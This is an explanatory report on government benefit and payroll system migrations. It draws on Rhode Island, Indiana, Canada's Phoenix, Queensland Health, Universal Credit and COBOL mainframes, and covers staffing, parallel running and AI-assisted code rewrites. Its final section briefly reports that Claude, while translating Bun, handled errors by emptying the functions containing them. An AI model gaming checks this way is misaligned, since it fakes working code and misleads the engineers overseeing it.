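Rhode Island Government's *UHIP Report* summarises the state's own review, which concluded that Deloitte had delivered a broken system and that the state should not have gone ahead with the layoffs. The department said it would recall some of the laid-off staff. A few months later Deloitte agreed to a $27 million credit, part of which paid for temporary staff, according to Rhode Island Government's *Governor Raimondo Secures $27 Million Credit from Deloitte*. Pending non-medical applications fell from 5,500 to about 2,800 in roughly a month. Deloitte had also added more than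 130 people to its own team, so it is unclear how much the extra caseworkers contributed to the fall.

The improvement did not last. In November 2017 a federal judge hearing a lawsuit over late food assistance appointed a special master to supervise the state, according to the ACLU of Rhode Island, a civil liberties group that brought the case. An order in the Office of the Special Master's *Gemmell v. Hawkins* required the department to hire experienced staff from an outside company for its call centre and related office work. In early 2018 the state still had 4,011 overdue applications, according to The Providence Journal's *R.I. lawmakers told benefits backlog still in the thousands* (2018), and had restored the staff it cut at launch. The lawsuit ended only after the state processed at least 96 percent of food assistance applications on time in 11 of 12 months.

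Rhode Island justified UHIP by the savings it expected from removing ineligible people from the benefit rolls faster and with fewer workers. The state's Office of the Auditor General found that caseloads had instead risen significantly because the functions for removing those people did not work properly.

It also found that too few state employees understood both the benefit rules and the technology. A project needs such people to design the system, question the vendor and test the software before launch, and they usually come from the staff who run daily operations. An agency that releases experienced caseworkers early may therefore lose its best testers. Raimondo told The Public's Radio that the state also had too few good technical staff to hold Deloitte accountable.

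### Indiana's transfer of caseworkers to IBM's partners

Indiana tried to avoid losing its caseworkers, whose average tenure was more than ten years. Texas had hired Accenture to automate eligibility decisions for children's health insurance, then cancelled the contract in 2007 after a trial in two counties wrongly ended thousands of cases. Zach Main, who ran Indiana's welfare division, criticised Texas for relying on inexperienced call-centre workers and told Government Technology that Indiana's caseworkers were "too valuable to let them go off to other places".

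The state therefore required IBM's coalition of contractors to hire welfare agency employees. About 1,500 of the agency's 2,200 employees moved to the contractors starting in March 2007, seven months before the first counties switched to the new system. The rest stayed with the state to make final decisions on eligibility.

Keeping people employed did not preserve the way they had worked. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, describe how each local caseworker had guided a set of families through their applications. Under the new system, staff took tasks from a computerised queue, and applicants reached a different person every time they called. Many call-centre workers had too little training. The backlog of documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009.

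Indiana introduced the system in 59 of its 92 counties before halting the expansion in January 2009, which let Wu and Meyer compare counties with and without it. They used records on nearly three million benefit recipients and left out the two most populous counties, which had kept the old system. A year after the change, enrolment in the automated counties was lower than it would otherwise have been, by 15 percent for food assistance, 24 percent for cash welfare and 4 percent for Medicaid. Medicaid enrolment was still 2 percent lower four years after the state dismantled the system.

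Wu and Meyer found that people who dropped out when they had to renew their benefits tended to be poorer and less educated, and were more often disabled, so the fall in enrolment at that stage did not come mainly from removing ineligible people. Among new applicants, though, the system mostly deterred people in less need. These estimates cover everything that changed in the automated counties, including the software, the call centres and the loss of a personal caseworker, so they do not measure the effect of moving staff alone.

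State employees made the final decisions throughout, but that did not protect a claimant whose documents went missing before anyone opened the file. Rules that reserve only the last step of a case for civil servants have this weakness.

The state also began losing staff before it transferred anyone. Caseworkers started leaving as early as 2005 because they expected the governor to outsource their jobs, according to IBJ, an Indianapolis business newspaper. A lawyer for about 150 benefit recipients told the paper it was "unthinkable to pull the plug" on the contractors, since they now ran the system.

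Before Indiana could end IBM's contract in 2009, it needed a working replacement. IBJ's *Indiana releases details of new welfare system* describes teams of five to ten state and private employees, each assigned to cases in a specific county. The state could form these teams partly because many people who knew the work were still available, though some now worked for contractors.

Indiana's exit from its contract with IBM was expensive and slow. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *State v. International Business Machines Corp* (2016) reports that the state's supreme court held that IBM had seriously breached the contract, but let stand awards to IBM of $40 million in assignment fees and about $9.5 million for equipment. More than six years after the termination, a lower court still had to calculate the damages IBM owed the state.

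### Bad software and missing staff

Extra staff alone would not have prevented the wrongful fraud accusations in Michigan, because most of the MiDAS system's findings took effect without human review. The agency would also have had to assign caseworkers to review the findings.

The staff cuts may explain much of the Phoenix backlog. In the year before launch, the Miramichi centre had 23,000 more files than it could handle, and outstanding requests grew by about 4,500 a month. The launch brought another 92,000 files, which raised the excess to 115,000, five times as many. If the monthly growth had increased in proportion, it would have reached about 22,400 requests, close to the actual average of about 23,500 from January 2016 to June 2017.

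By this rough calculation, a shortage of advisors could have produced a backlog of that size even if Phoenix had been no worse than the old system. The close match is partly luck, because files had arrived gradually during 2015 and the government added staff after the launch. But the calculation suggests that the plan would have failed if Phoenix had merely fallen well short of making each advisor almost three times as productive.

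The software also made the advisors' work harder. They could not use parts of it for about five of every ten working days, because entering some kinds of data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors. They had to process retroactive pay by hand. The share of employees with an error in their pay rose from 30 percent in April 2016 to 51 percent a year later.

The published figures do not allow a comparison between the 55 departments that kept their advisors and the 46 that did not, because the error rates combine the two groups and the backlog figures cover only the 46. Of the seven departments that the Auditor General of Canada examined most closely, two had kept their own advisors. All seven had significant difficulty supplying Phoenix with accurate information on time. Keeping experienced staff evidently did not solve every problem, though it may have made the problems smaller.

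All these examples come from failures, which auditors and courts tend to investigate, so they cannot show how often an agency releases staff early without harm. Automation can also help claimants. Wu and Meyer contrast their results with earlier research on the benefits of automatic enrolment and new enrolment technology. They mention that Florida replaced caseworkers with online questionnaires in 2004, which let it reduce its welfare staff. But the state asked thousands of community organisations, with little funding or training, to provide computers and help with casework. A fair assessment of Florida's staff cut would count the hours those organisations spent as well as the salaries the state saved.

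### Tests to meet before releasing anyone

Indiana had promised to complete each phase of its rollout successfully before starting the next. Callers overwhelmed the call centres soon after the first 12 counties switched, but the state added 27 counties five months later and another 20 two months after that. A general promise is easy to set aside when a deadline approaches, so an agency needs numerical tests, written before the launch, and a rule against cutting any post until the system has passed them.

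An agency first needs to measure how many cases ordinary staff finish in a day with the new system. Suppose the invented agency's 120 caseworkers spend about 25 minutes on each of its 2,000 daily claims, and the business case is based on new software cutting this to 15. The agency would then need 72 people and could release 48. If claims actually take 20 minutes, it needs 96 people. If it had already released the 48, the remaining 72 would finish about 1,510 claims a day, and after 60 working days more than 29,000 people would be waiting.

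Keeping all 120 staff for those three months would cost about £460,000 more than employing 72. All of that extra money would be wasted if the software worked as promised, but only half would be if claims took 20 minutes. For Phoenix, postponing the savings by a year would have cost about $70 million, while the Auditor General of Canada estimated that the failure cost the government hundreds of millions. Keeping more advisors would not have prevented all of that loss, but preventing a small part of it would have covered their pay.

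The measurement should include difficult claims and any work that the software was supposed to do but cannot. If the project drops a function, its managers should estimate how many hours staff will spend doing that work by hand, and the agency should keep enough extra people to cover those hours. Suppose the invented agency's software cannot handle self-employed claimants, who make up a tenth of the intake and take 45 minutes each by hand. If every other claim takes 15 minutes, the agency needs 86 people instead of 72.

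Before an agency releases staff, its backlog must also be stable or shrinking, and its error rate must be no higher than it was under the old system. The trial must last long enough for every type of case to come up. In Indiana, people on cash welfare renewed their benefits every six months, people on food assistance every six to twelve, and most people on Medicaid every twelve. A three-month trial would have missed most Medicaid renewals, and renewal was when the system removed the people in greatest need. A benefits agency should therefore wait about a year before making large permanent staff cuts, unless it can test enough renewals earlier.

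Staff should also rehearse for a system that is running but producing wrong results. They need to know who can stop payments, how to find the affected cases and which work to do by hand. At the invented agency, 70 of the remaining caseworkers must be able to decide claims without the software, so that 54 are at work on any day to handle the 500 urgent claims. If only the people about to leave can do this, the agency is not ready to release them.

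Someone outside the project should judge whether the new system is ready to replace staff. Before Phoenix went live, the head of the department heard about it only from the executives in charge of the project. Those executives also approved the interview list for an outside review of the system's readiness, and everyone on the list worked on the project. The review concluded that Phoenix was ready, despite recording serious concerns about untested contingency plans and security. In Rhode Island, Deloitte's reports rated all the major functions "green" before the launch. An internal auditor or another agency could check the figures, provided it can talk to caseworkers and delay the job cuts.

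Even after the system passes, the agency can start with the staff cuts that are easiest to reverse, in case the system later fails. It can end overtime and temporary contracts first, then leave vacancies unfilled or lend people to other departments with a right to call them back. Offering all staff a payment to leave is riskier, because the people the agency most needs may accept. The same risk arises as soon as staff hear that their jobs will be cut, as it did in Indiana, so an agency may need to pay key caseworkers a bonus to stay until the system has passed.

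Waiting for people to leave is slow but may be affordable. If 15 percent of the invented agency's staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, it will shrink from 120 people to about 74 in three years. Keeping the surplus staff during that time would cost about £2.7 million, roughly what the agency would eventually save in a year and a half. Everyone who remained would have joined before the new software arrived, but they would still need regular practice at deciding claims by hand.

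The agency should stop cutting staff at the number needed to run the new system or the number needed for manual fallback, whichever is larger. At 15 minutes per claim, the new system needs 72 people and manual fallback needs 70, so the agency could release only two more people even if the software were much faster.

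## Running old and new systems side by side before switching over

Experienced staff can correct a new system's mistakes, but it is cheaper to find them while the old system is still doing the work. Whether an agency can do this depends on how it manages the cutover, the moment or period when work moves from one system to the other. There are four main cutover methods, and agencies often combine them.

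| Method | What it reveals | What it costs | When the way back closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | Nothing beyond earlier tests until everyone depends on the new system | The least, because there is no overlap | Often within days |
| In stages, by region, case type or department | Faults that affect the first groups to move | Two systems, and staff who know each, for months or years | Group by group, then for good once the old system can no longer take everyone back |
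| Parallel running, with both systems handling the same cases | Differences between the two sets of results | Double processing, plus the work of tracing differences | When the agency stops updating the old system |
| A pilot with a way back | How staff and claimants cope with the new system in real work | A delay, and duplicate records for a small group | On a date the agency sets in advance |

An agency loses the ability to return to its old system mainly because that system's records go out of date. Suppose the invented agency moves all 2,000 daily claims at once and decides after ten working days that it must go back. By then, 20,000 claims exist only in the new system. At five minutes each, copying them into the old one would take all 120 staff about two days. After 60 working days, it would take about 12 days, during which nobody could decide new claims. An automatic link that sends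 each day's records to the old system would avoid this, but the agency has to build and test it before the cutover. The agency must also keep entering rule changes in the old system and retain people who can run it.

A pilot is useful only if managers are willing to act on what it reveals. Canada cancelled its Phoenix pilot because the software had major defects, then launched the system anyway.

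### How a parallel run works

In a parallel run, the old system keeps making the real payments while the new one processes copies of the same cases with its payments switched off. A random sample of cases shows how the new system handles ordinary work but includes few rare cases, so the agency should add some from closed files. The run must also last long enough to cover renewals, late corrections and a change of rates, because a system may calculate new awards correctly but fail to amend old ones.

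During a parallel run, both systems need the same facts, rules and cut-off time. If the project team copies the data across electronically, the run tests only the calculation. To test the screens and the speed of data entry, staff have to enter some claims into both systems. If each claim takes 25 minutes, entering 100 claims a day a second time would occupy six people.

Next, the agency compares the two systems' decision, amount and start date for each claim. Comparing only totals can miss errors, since one person's overpayment can cancel out another's underpayment.

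When the two systems calculate different awards for the same claim, a caseworker traces the cause by working out the award by hand from the regulations. The error may be in the old system, the new one or the data, and some differences may reflect a deliberate change of policy. If nobody at the agency can do this calculation, the agency can only assume that the old system is right. The caseworker should also check some claims on which the systems agree, in case both make the same mistake.

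Suppose the invented agency compares 10,000 claims, a week's intake, and has decided in advance to switch if no more than 2 percent differ.

| Claim type | Claims | Differences | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees and people out of work | 8,000 | 24 | 0.3% |
| Self-employed people | 1,950 | 46 | 2.4% |
| People with a foreign pension | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| All | 10,000 | 120 | 1.2% |

The new system passes when judged by the average, even though its results differ for every claimant with a foreign pension. Tracing the 120 differences takes 90 hours, at 45 minutes each. Caseworkers find that 50 occur because the new system ignores foreign pensions, 15 come from its other faults, and 25 come from rent figures missing from the copied data. The remaining 30 are the old system's mistakes, so the run also identifies 30 people whose current awards are wrong. If the agency had switched based on the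 average, about ten people with foreign pensions would have received a wrong award every day, or 2,500 in a year.

The agency should therefore set a limit on errors for each type of claim, such as a rate below 1 percent and no known error that would leave someone without money. Rare types need more cases than a week's intake provides. Even if all 50 foreign-pension claims matched, the true error rate could be almost 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes about 300 claims without an error, so the agency would need another 250 from closed files. After each repair it should run the whole set again, because fixing one fault can create another. Any type that still fails can stay on the old system for now.

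### Queensland Health's payroll launch

Queensland Health, which runs public hospitals in the Australian state, moved about 78,000 employees to a new payroll system on 14 March 2010. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems governance and control* (2010), the old system, LATTICE, lost its supplier's support in 2008. IBM was to replace it by August 2008 for 6.19 million Australian dollars, starting from a version already in use at the state's housing department. That department had about 1,300 employees and one set of pay conditions, while Queensland Health had 13 sets and some 24,000 combinations of pay rules. The housing department's launch had slow payroll runs and weak user support, and both problems recurred at Queensland Health.

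The project compared the two systems, but its comparisons could not reliably find errors. In July 2009 it compared individual pay for a tenth of employees. It then changed the software many times without repeating that test. The last comparison, in February 2010, used only average fortnightly totals and left out casual staff and overtime. The totals differed by just $30,000, against a normal fortnightly payroll of $210 million. But overpaying 5,000 people by $200 each and underpaying 4,850 others by the same amount would produce the same difference. After the launch, casual staff reported significant problems with their pay.

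SAP, which made the payroll software, had recommended comparing a full pay run. The project board refused because of the size and complexity of the task. The comparison would certainly have been difficult, because staff had to correct about 20 percent of LATTICE's pays each cycle and its raw results were therefore a poor standard. But the board put no other check in its place. When the system kept failing trials by its future users, the board also reclassified some major defects as minor and let the system pass with others unresolved, provided there was a plan to manage them.

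The Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry (2013) concluded that the decision to launch had "miscarried". Board members feared that the old payroll system, LATTICE, would collapse and leave everyone unpaid, so they did not properly weigh the risks of the new one. An expert witness called their attitude "Plan A or die". The head of payroll testified that LATTICE might have lasted another six months, although she thought a proper solution would take two years. The manager responsible for supporting LATTICE said his team would have kept it going because there was no alternative, but at increasing risk.

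The departments could return to LATTICE only until the new system produced its first pay, according to their response to the audit. The worst problems appeared after that. Jane Stewart, a senior manager at the state's technology agency, considered the first pay a success, despite slow screens and a brief crash. But it included no retrospective changes, such as corrections to an earlier fortnight's roster. Those began with the second pay run, on 4 April, when the system slowed further and errors accumulated faster than expected. Missing data blocked the third run until two specialists found a way to complete it. Stewart said staff would not have been paid without them.

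A parallel run lasting three fortnights, with late roster changes, would probably have exposed many of the wrong pay amounts. At full volume, it might also have exposed the slow processing. But a backlog of unentered changes was a major cause of wrong pay, and the run would not have shown how slowly payroll staff worked with unfamiliar screens unless they had entered the rosters in both systems.

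The launch led to more than 35,000 payroll anomalies, according to iTnews' *QLD Health payroll bungle to cost $1.25 billion* (2012). Three years later, about 1,000 staff were processing pay by hand, according to GovTechReview's *Qld Health payroll report slams worst-ever IT project* (2013). *Evidence of Testing* (Ross, 2013), a blog post from the firm that tested the system, quotes the inquiry's estimate that the system would cost about $1.2 billion over eight years. The state would have spent some of that on payroll anyway. Still, one board member put the cost of delay at $1 million a month, so six more months of testing would have cost about $6 million.

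### The long move to Universal Credit

Britain moved to Universal Credit in stages and kept the six benefits it was replacing running for years. The National Audit Office's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024) traces the delays. In 2010 the Department for Work and Pensions planned to transfer eight million households by 2017, but about 2.2 million were still on the old benefits in March 2023. By early 2024 the department expected to finish in 2028, though ministers later brought that date forward.

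A parallel run could not have shown whether Universal Credit worked, because its rules differ from the old ones and both systems could be correct while producing different awards. The staged move tested whether people would make the new claim that the transfer required. The department tried the process on 1,848 claimants in 2022, and its plans assumed that 3 percent of households would not move. By December 2023, 31,500 of the 148,700 completed cases (21 percent) had ended with the old benefit stopped and no new claim. Nearly all of these households had received only tax credits, and the department raised its forecast of the share of that group that would not claim to 26 percent. It still did not fully understand why people had not claimed, so it could not be sure that they were getting the money they were entitled to.

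The overlap also gave the department a comparison group. In early 2018, single people without children who claimed Universal Credit were two percentage points more likely to work within six months than those who claimed the old unemployment benefit. After 2018, too few people claimed the old benefit to continue the comparison.

Although the old benefits were still running, the National Audit Office (2018) found that returning to them would be complex and expensive. Only about 10 percent of the eventual number of claimants had started on Universal Credit, but the department had by then changed its jobcentres, its computer systems and the way 12,000 people worked.

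By December 2023 the expected cost of implementing Universal Credit had reached £2.9 billion, £912 million more than in the 2018 plan. The longer timetable was one reason, along with inflation and new measures against fraud, so the cost of running the old and new systems side by side is unclear. Each claim initially cost £699 to run, against a target of £173 by 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *Rolling out Universal Credit*. The MJ, a local government magazine, reported that the figure had fallen to £301 by February 2020.

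Claimants can also lose money when an overlap goes on too long. Ministers had postponed moving 600,000 people from an illness and disability benefit to Universal Credit. The delay was meant to save nearly £1 billion, because as a group they would have received more under Universal Credit. The department estimated that 51 percent of them would have been better off, by about £130 a month on average. They could switch voluntarily, but then they would not qualify for the top-up that protects people whose new award is lower.

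An agency that keeps an old system too long may also have to handle an emergency with it. The DWP received 2.4 million Universal Credit claims in the first three months of the pandemic and concluded that the old benefits could not have provided support as quickly. It achieved this speed partly by suspending some checks, and fraud and error increased.

### Canada's shorter overlap for Dayforce

Canada plans to move about 100 departments and agencies from Phoenix to Dayforce in waves, starting with three organisations in 2027. It will run both pay systems until the last department has moved. The original plan was to finish by 2034, but in January 2026 the government cut about three years from the schedule. The Auditor General of Canada reports that it did so partly to limit the cost and complexity of running two pay systems. All departments are now due to move by March 2031, according to Global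 News' *Progress on Phoenix pay system backlog is ‘limited,’ auditor general finds* (2026).

The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025) puts spending on technology for the current pay and human resources systems at $252.5 million for 2025–26. If that cost stayed the same until the last department left, ending the overlap three years earlier would save about $760 million. The real saving would be smaller, because the cost would probably fall as departments moved. A shorter overlap also means fewer years of entering every change in pay rules twice. Phoenix's supplier could stop supporting it as early as 2036, so finishing in 2031 leaves five years to spare instead of two.

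The Auditor General of Canada warned that the department in charge needs to identify the risks of the shorter schedule early, monitor them regularly and reduce them, to avoid pay problems like those that followed the Phoenix launch. One risk is having less time to clear the backlog before the move. The backlog fell by about 73,000 requests in the six months to September 2025, and at that rate it would be cleared in about another 19 months, well before 2031. But the oldest requests may be harder to resolve, and job cuts could create many new ones.

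Shortening the schedule does not have to reduce parallel running. Most of the cost of overlap comes from running two systems for different departments. Comparing their results for the same employees is a much smaller task. The government began such comparisons in November 2025, checking gross and net pay for the same people and pay periods, and scheduled a larger round for April to June 2026. It said this testing had helped confirm that Dayforce calculates pay correctly, but did not publish a mismatch rate with that statement. It also said its first payroll run in Dayforce had shown where the system needed adjustment.

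The unusual cases will need the most testing. The Government of Canada's *Final advisory report* counts 18 complex gaps between what Dayforce does and what the government needs. Closing them will require policy changes, agreements with unions or custom software. The first wave consists of a nuclear regulator, an information technology agency and the procurement department. They probably employ few people with pay as irregular as that of prison officers or ships' crews, so their success would be weak evidence that later waves will succeed. Each wave needs its own comparison of the old and new systems, and someone with the authority to postpone the wave.

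### When the new system is an AI model

Conventional benefits software gives the same answer each time it receives the same claim, and so does old code that AI has translated into a modern language. But a language model that reads a claimant's documents and recommends a decision may give different answers to the same claim, because such models often choose their words partly at random. Small variations can remain even with this randomness turned off.

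A single comparison can therefore miss errors. If a model decides a particular claim wrongly in one run out of five, a single run has an 80 percent chance of missing the error. Five runs have a 67 percent chance of catching it, and ten have an 89 percent chance. The agency needs to limit both how often the model is wrong and how often it gives different decisions on the same claim.

Agreement with the old system is also weaker evidence of accuracy for a model than for a conventional program. If the developer trained the model on the agency's past decisions, it may repeat the mistakes in them. A better test is to compare the model's decisions with those caseworkers have made independently on the same claims. Caseworkers may also have to read the model's explanations, because two letters can give the same reasons in different words, or different reasons for the same amount.

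The comparison applies only to the model version the agency tested. A vendor's update might improve decisions about self-employed people but worsen those about foreign pensions. The contract should require notice of any change and let the agency stay on the tested version while it checks the new one. Vendors eventually withdraw old versions, so the agency will need to repeat the comparison throughout the system's life. It should keep several hundred claims of each important type, with confirmed answers, and run them several times on every new version. The vendor should not see these claims, because it could tune the model to them. Caseworkers must update the answers whenever the rules change.

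Even if the vendor changes nothing, the comparison gradually becomes outdated as new kinds of work and new documents appear in claims. By then the old system may be gone, leaving staff as the only independent source of answers. At the invented agency, the 70 people who practise regularly decide 700 live claims by hand each quarter before the software processes them. If the model's error rate rose from 1 to 3 percent, its errors among those claims would rise from about 7 to about 21, enough for a manager to notice. But only three or four of the 700 claims would involve a foreign pension, so the agency should deliberately include more of that type.

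## Keeping people who understand old mainframe systems

A caseworker who decides a claim by hand works from the regulations and the manual, but some of the rules an agency applies may exist only in its software. Over decades, programmers turn laws, court rulings and internal decisions into code, and the papers that explained those decisions disappear. Only the people who can read the code then know how the agency calculates an award. Manual fallback depends on them as well as on caseworkers, who cannot write a correct manual procedure without their help. They are also the only people who can repair the system and end the outage.

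### Rules that exist only in code

A mainframe is a large central computer that handles huge numbers of transactions reliably. Many agencies bought their first one in the 1960s or 1970s and have replaced the hardware several times since, but they still use the old programs. Many of these are written in COBOL, a language for business records that dates from the late 1950s. Others are in assembly language, which is closer to the machine's own instructions and much harder to read. The system often collects the day's changes and processes them overnight as a batch, running the programs in a fixed order.

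Suppose that in April 1991 the invented benefits agency abolished a small housing supplement but promised that existing claimants would keep it. A programmer added two lines:

```
IF CLAIM-START < 19910406 AND BREAK-DAYS < 57
    ADD 4.15 TO WEEKLY-AWARD.
```

They add £4.15 a week for anyone who has claimed since before 6 April 1991 without a break of more than eight weeks. The agency has lost the circular that announced this promise, and its current manual does not mention the promise. A caseworker who decides such a claim by hand will award £4.15 a week too little, and so will a new system built from the manual.

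These two lines are easy to read, but it is harder to know that they exist among millions of others, or that a program that runs earlier in the night sometimes resets the count of break days. A COBOL programmer from a bank would understand the language on the first day but might need months to learn such details.

*Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, identifies the 11 federal systems most in need of replacement among 69 that agencies submitted. Eight of the 11 use outdated languages. Six of those eight run on hardware and software that are still supported, so replacing the hardware would not fix the language problem. The two Treasury Department systems on the list, 59 and 51 years old, use COBOL and assembly language, and GAO notes that fewer and fewer people have the skills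 to maintain them.

Only three of the 11 systems had a complete replacement plan. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of the ten systems on a similar list from 2019. An agency with a system like these should therefore expect to need the old skills for years after the planned replacement date.

### The Individual Master File

The Individual Master File, which dates from the 1960s, holds the tax accounts of individual Americans, and nearly all other Internal Revenue Service (IRS) systems depend on it. The IRS began replacing it in 2009 and had spent $2 billion on the work by September 2024, according to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025).

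The completion date has moved repeatedly. One milestone slipped by nine years, from 2014 to 2023. The IRS then set 2030 as the date for full replacement. GAO's *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements* reports that the IRS no longer had that target after it suspended two essential projects and moved their staff to other work. By September 2024 the target was 2028. In March 2025 the IRS paused all its modernisation programs to reconsider its priorities.

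Part of the replacement is now in use, about nine years after work on it began. In April 2016 the IRS started rewriting two of the file's most complex programs in Java, a modern language, and the new versions have run in production since mid-2025, according to the *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*.

GAO warned in 2018 that the IRS was short of staff with critical skills for its old systems. The agency had carried out all 21 recommendations from that review by February 2024, but the shortage remains. According to the capital plan, fewer and fewer new employees know the old programming languages, and those who do know them are old enough to retire.

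The IRS had lost about 19 percent of its staff, or 19,000 people, by October 2025, according to inspector general figures reported by FedScoop. That total does not show how many could read assembly language. The 2026 filing season still went better than expected in most respects, although FedScoop reported that staff shortages and late technology had added to the backlog. An old system can run for a long time with few people maintaining it. The agency needs those people most when the law changes or a program fails in an unfamiliar way, and one good season is weak evidence of how it would cope then.

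Modernisation can also increase the number of systems that staff have to understand. The IRS has more than 60 systems for managing cases and began combining them in 2015. *Although Enterprise Case Management Modernization Has Begun* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the agency had not shut down any of the old ones. The capital plan does list the retirement of one system in the 2025 fiscal year. The IRS had spent $634 million on the project by September 2024.

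### Social Security's COBOL

The Social Security Administration had more than 60 million lines of COBOL in June 2010, according to an audit by its inspector general (SSA OIG), *The Social Security Administration's Software Modernization* (2012). The code processed the agency's main work, including retirement and disability claims. The audit's summary found no strategic plan for converting the code.

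Four years later the amount of COBOL was about the same. In Route Fifty's *Rewriting business processes key to SSA modernization* (2016), the agency's chief information officer, Robert Klopp, said he was scared because most of the people who had built the systems 30 years earlier still worked there and would soon retire. The agency began a five-year plan to replace its core systems in October 2017. After the pandemic began, it turned to projects the public would see, according to PYMNTS's *DOGE Plans to Update Outdated SSA Coding Language*. By September 2024 it was writing another plan, according to SSA OIG's *Legacy Systems Modernization and Movement to Cloud Services* (2024).

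Some of this knowledge exists only inside the agency that built the system. In the 1980s the Social Security Administration wrote its own database system, MADAM, in COBOL and assembly language. A March 2025 Wired article, reprinted by RSN as *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*, reported that the agency's core systems had not changed substantially since then. Commissioner Frank Bisignano has said that many businesses still use COBOL, according to the blog Social Security News. The agency could therefore hire COBOL programmers, but they would not already know MADAM.

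Wired's article described a plan by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to move the agency off COBOL within months. A month later, an unnamed source said in Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI’s Help* (2025) that the move would take three years and cost about $1 billion, with help from AI.

In February 2025 the agency announced that it would reduce its staff by 7,000, about 12 percent, according to GovExec's *SSA head wants to beef up agency tech* (2025). An employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said that the experts who fix stuck payments one by one were leaving, and that some people could go without benefits for months. By April 2026 the agency had 49,356 employees, according to slides published by Brookings (2026), which describe a rapid decline in staffing.

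These sources do not include the number of programmers who left, so nobody outside the agency can tell how much of its knowledge of the old code went with them. The slides also describe a virtual hiring freeze, which may do more lasting damage to a system like this than the departures, because an expert who stays another five years without training a successor still takes that knowledge with them when they leave.

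### The unemployment claims of 2020

The best-known shortage of COBOL programmers came in spring 2020, during the pandemic surge in unemployment claims. In April New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, publicly asked for volunteers who knew the language. Congress had just created a new benefit for self-employed people and added $600 a week to existing ones, and every state had to build both into its system within weeks.

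Volunteers could not have helped quickly with much of this work. To add a weekly supplement, a programmer has to know which program calculates the award, which one deducts tax, and which other programs use the result. The people who knew this were already working for the state or had retired from it.

Many commentators blamed COBOL itself for the delays, and some evidence supports this. The economist Michael Navarrete found that claimants in states with COBOL systems waited longer for their money, and that card spending fell further in those states than in others. But a state that has never replaced its COBOL may also have spent too little on its website, call centre and staff, and any of these could have caused the delays.

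States with newer systems failed too. Florida had replaced its system in 2013, and its website worked so badly in April 2020 that the state handed out paper applications. Michigan had replaced its old system with MiDAS, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The historian Mar Hicks argued that in New Jersey the COBOL programs kept working and the newer website, which used Java, broke down.

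COBOL was therefore probably a minor cause of the failures. Any system would have struggled with a surge of that size. The age of the code mattered mainly because so few people could change it safely.

### Remedies and their limits

An agency should start by listing its programs and, beside each one, the names of the people who could change it without help. Any program with only one name needs attention. GAO once found ten functions like this in the system that more than 60,000 IRS employees use every day to look up taxpayers' records.

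Phased retirement lets an expert work part-time while drawing part of a pension. Under the US government's scheme, employees work half-time and must generally spend at least a fifth of those hours mentoring, or about four hours a week and 200 a year. That is enough time to explain a few difficult programs thoroughly. But the agency immediately loses half of the expert's working time, and an expert who is tired of the job can retire fully instead.

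Retired programmers are more useful in an emergency than programmers who are new to the system, though their knowledge becomes less useful with every rule change. They can return quickly only if the agency has already arranged their contract, security clearance and computer access. The US government normally deducts the amount of a returning retiree's pension from their pay unless the agency obtains a waiver.

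Training apprentices is the only lasting way to maintain a supply of people who know the system. Apprentices learn best by making real changes that the expert checks. The agency can test an apprentice's progress by assigning a rule change from several years ago, providing the code as it stood before the change, and comparing the result with what the expert did. But the agency has to pay two people for one job, perhaps for years, and ambitious young programmers may not want to specialise in a system that their employer has promised to scrap.

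Documentation stays with the agency when staff retire. For each rule, it should give a plain description, the legal authority and a worked example. It soon goes out of date unless the agency updates it before installing any change. Extracting the rules from the code misses whatever staff do outside the system. In 2021 Britain's National Audit Office reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had underpaid more than 100,000 pensioners, many of them women whose pension should have risen when their husbands retired or died. Some of the errors dated back to 1985. The old computer system did not make all of these increases automatically, and an exact copy of its code would not have either. It relied on caseworkers to act on prompts, which they often missed.

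### Whether AI has removed the problem

Agencies kept people who could read old code partly because rewriting it took too long and cost too much, but AI has made rewriting faster and cheaper. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how one engineer used about 64 copies of the AI model Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days and cost about $165,000. Sumner, who created Bun and works for Claude's maker, Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

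GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program behind its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the work cost about $120,000 and took three weeks of the lead engineer's time. That engineer, Toub, thinks nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before AI agents (*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, 2026).

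At Sumner's cost of about 31 cents a line, translating Social Security's 60 million lines would cost about $18 million, less than 2 percent of the $1 billion in the 2025 plan. Even if old COBOL cost ten times as much to translate, the total would be under a fifth of that budget, so writing the new code is no longer the expensive part.

An agency can also benefit from a model without replacing its old system. The model can search millions of lines of code for every rule that affects a housing supplement, find the two lines from 1991 and explain them in English. A caseworker can then check the explanation against old awards. An agency that works this way needs far fewer people who can read COBOL.

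In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software researcher Arie van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to think that AI will let a few engineers modernise millions of lines of code in months. He was responding to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one engineer converting a million lines in a month. Sumner's rewrite ran at a rate of almost 1.5 million lines a month, so the difficulty of checking that the result is right is now a better objection than speed.

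### What made the rewrites checkable

Bun came with about 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. They were written in a third language, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new versions. Two other copies of Claude looked for faults in each change. Sumner also knew the original code well and read much of the translation beside it. He needed that knowledge to notice that, at one stage, Claude was dealing with errors by emptying the functions that contained them. He then changed the instructions.

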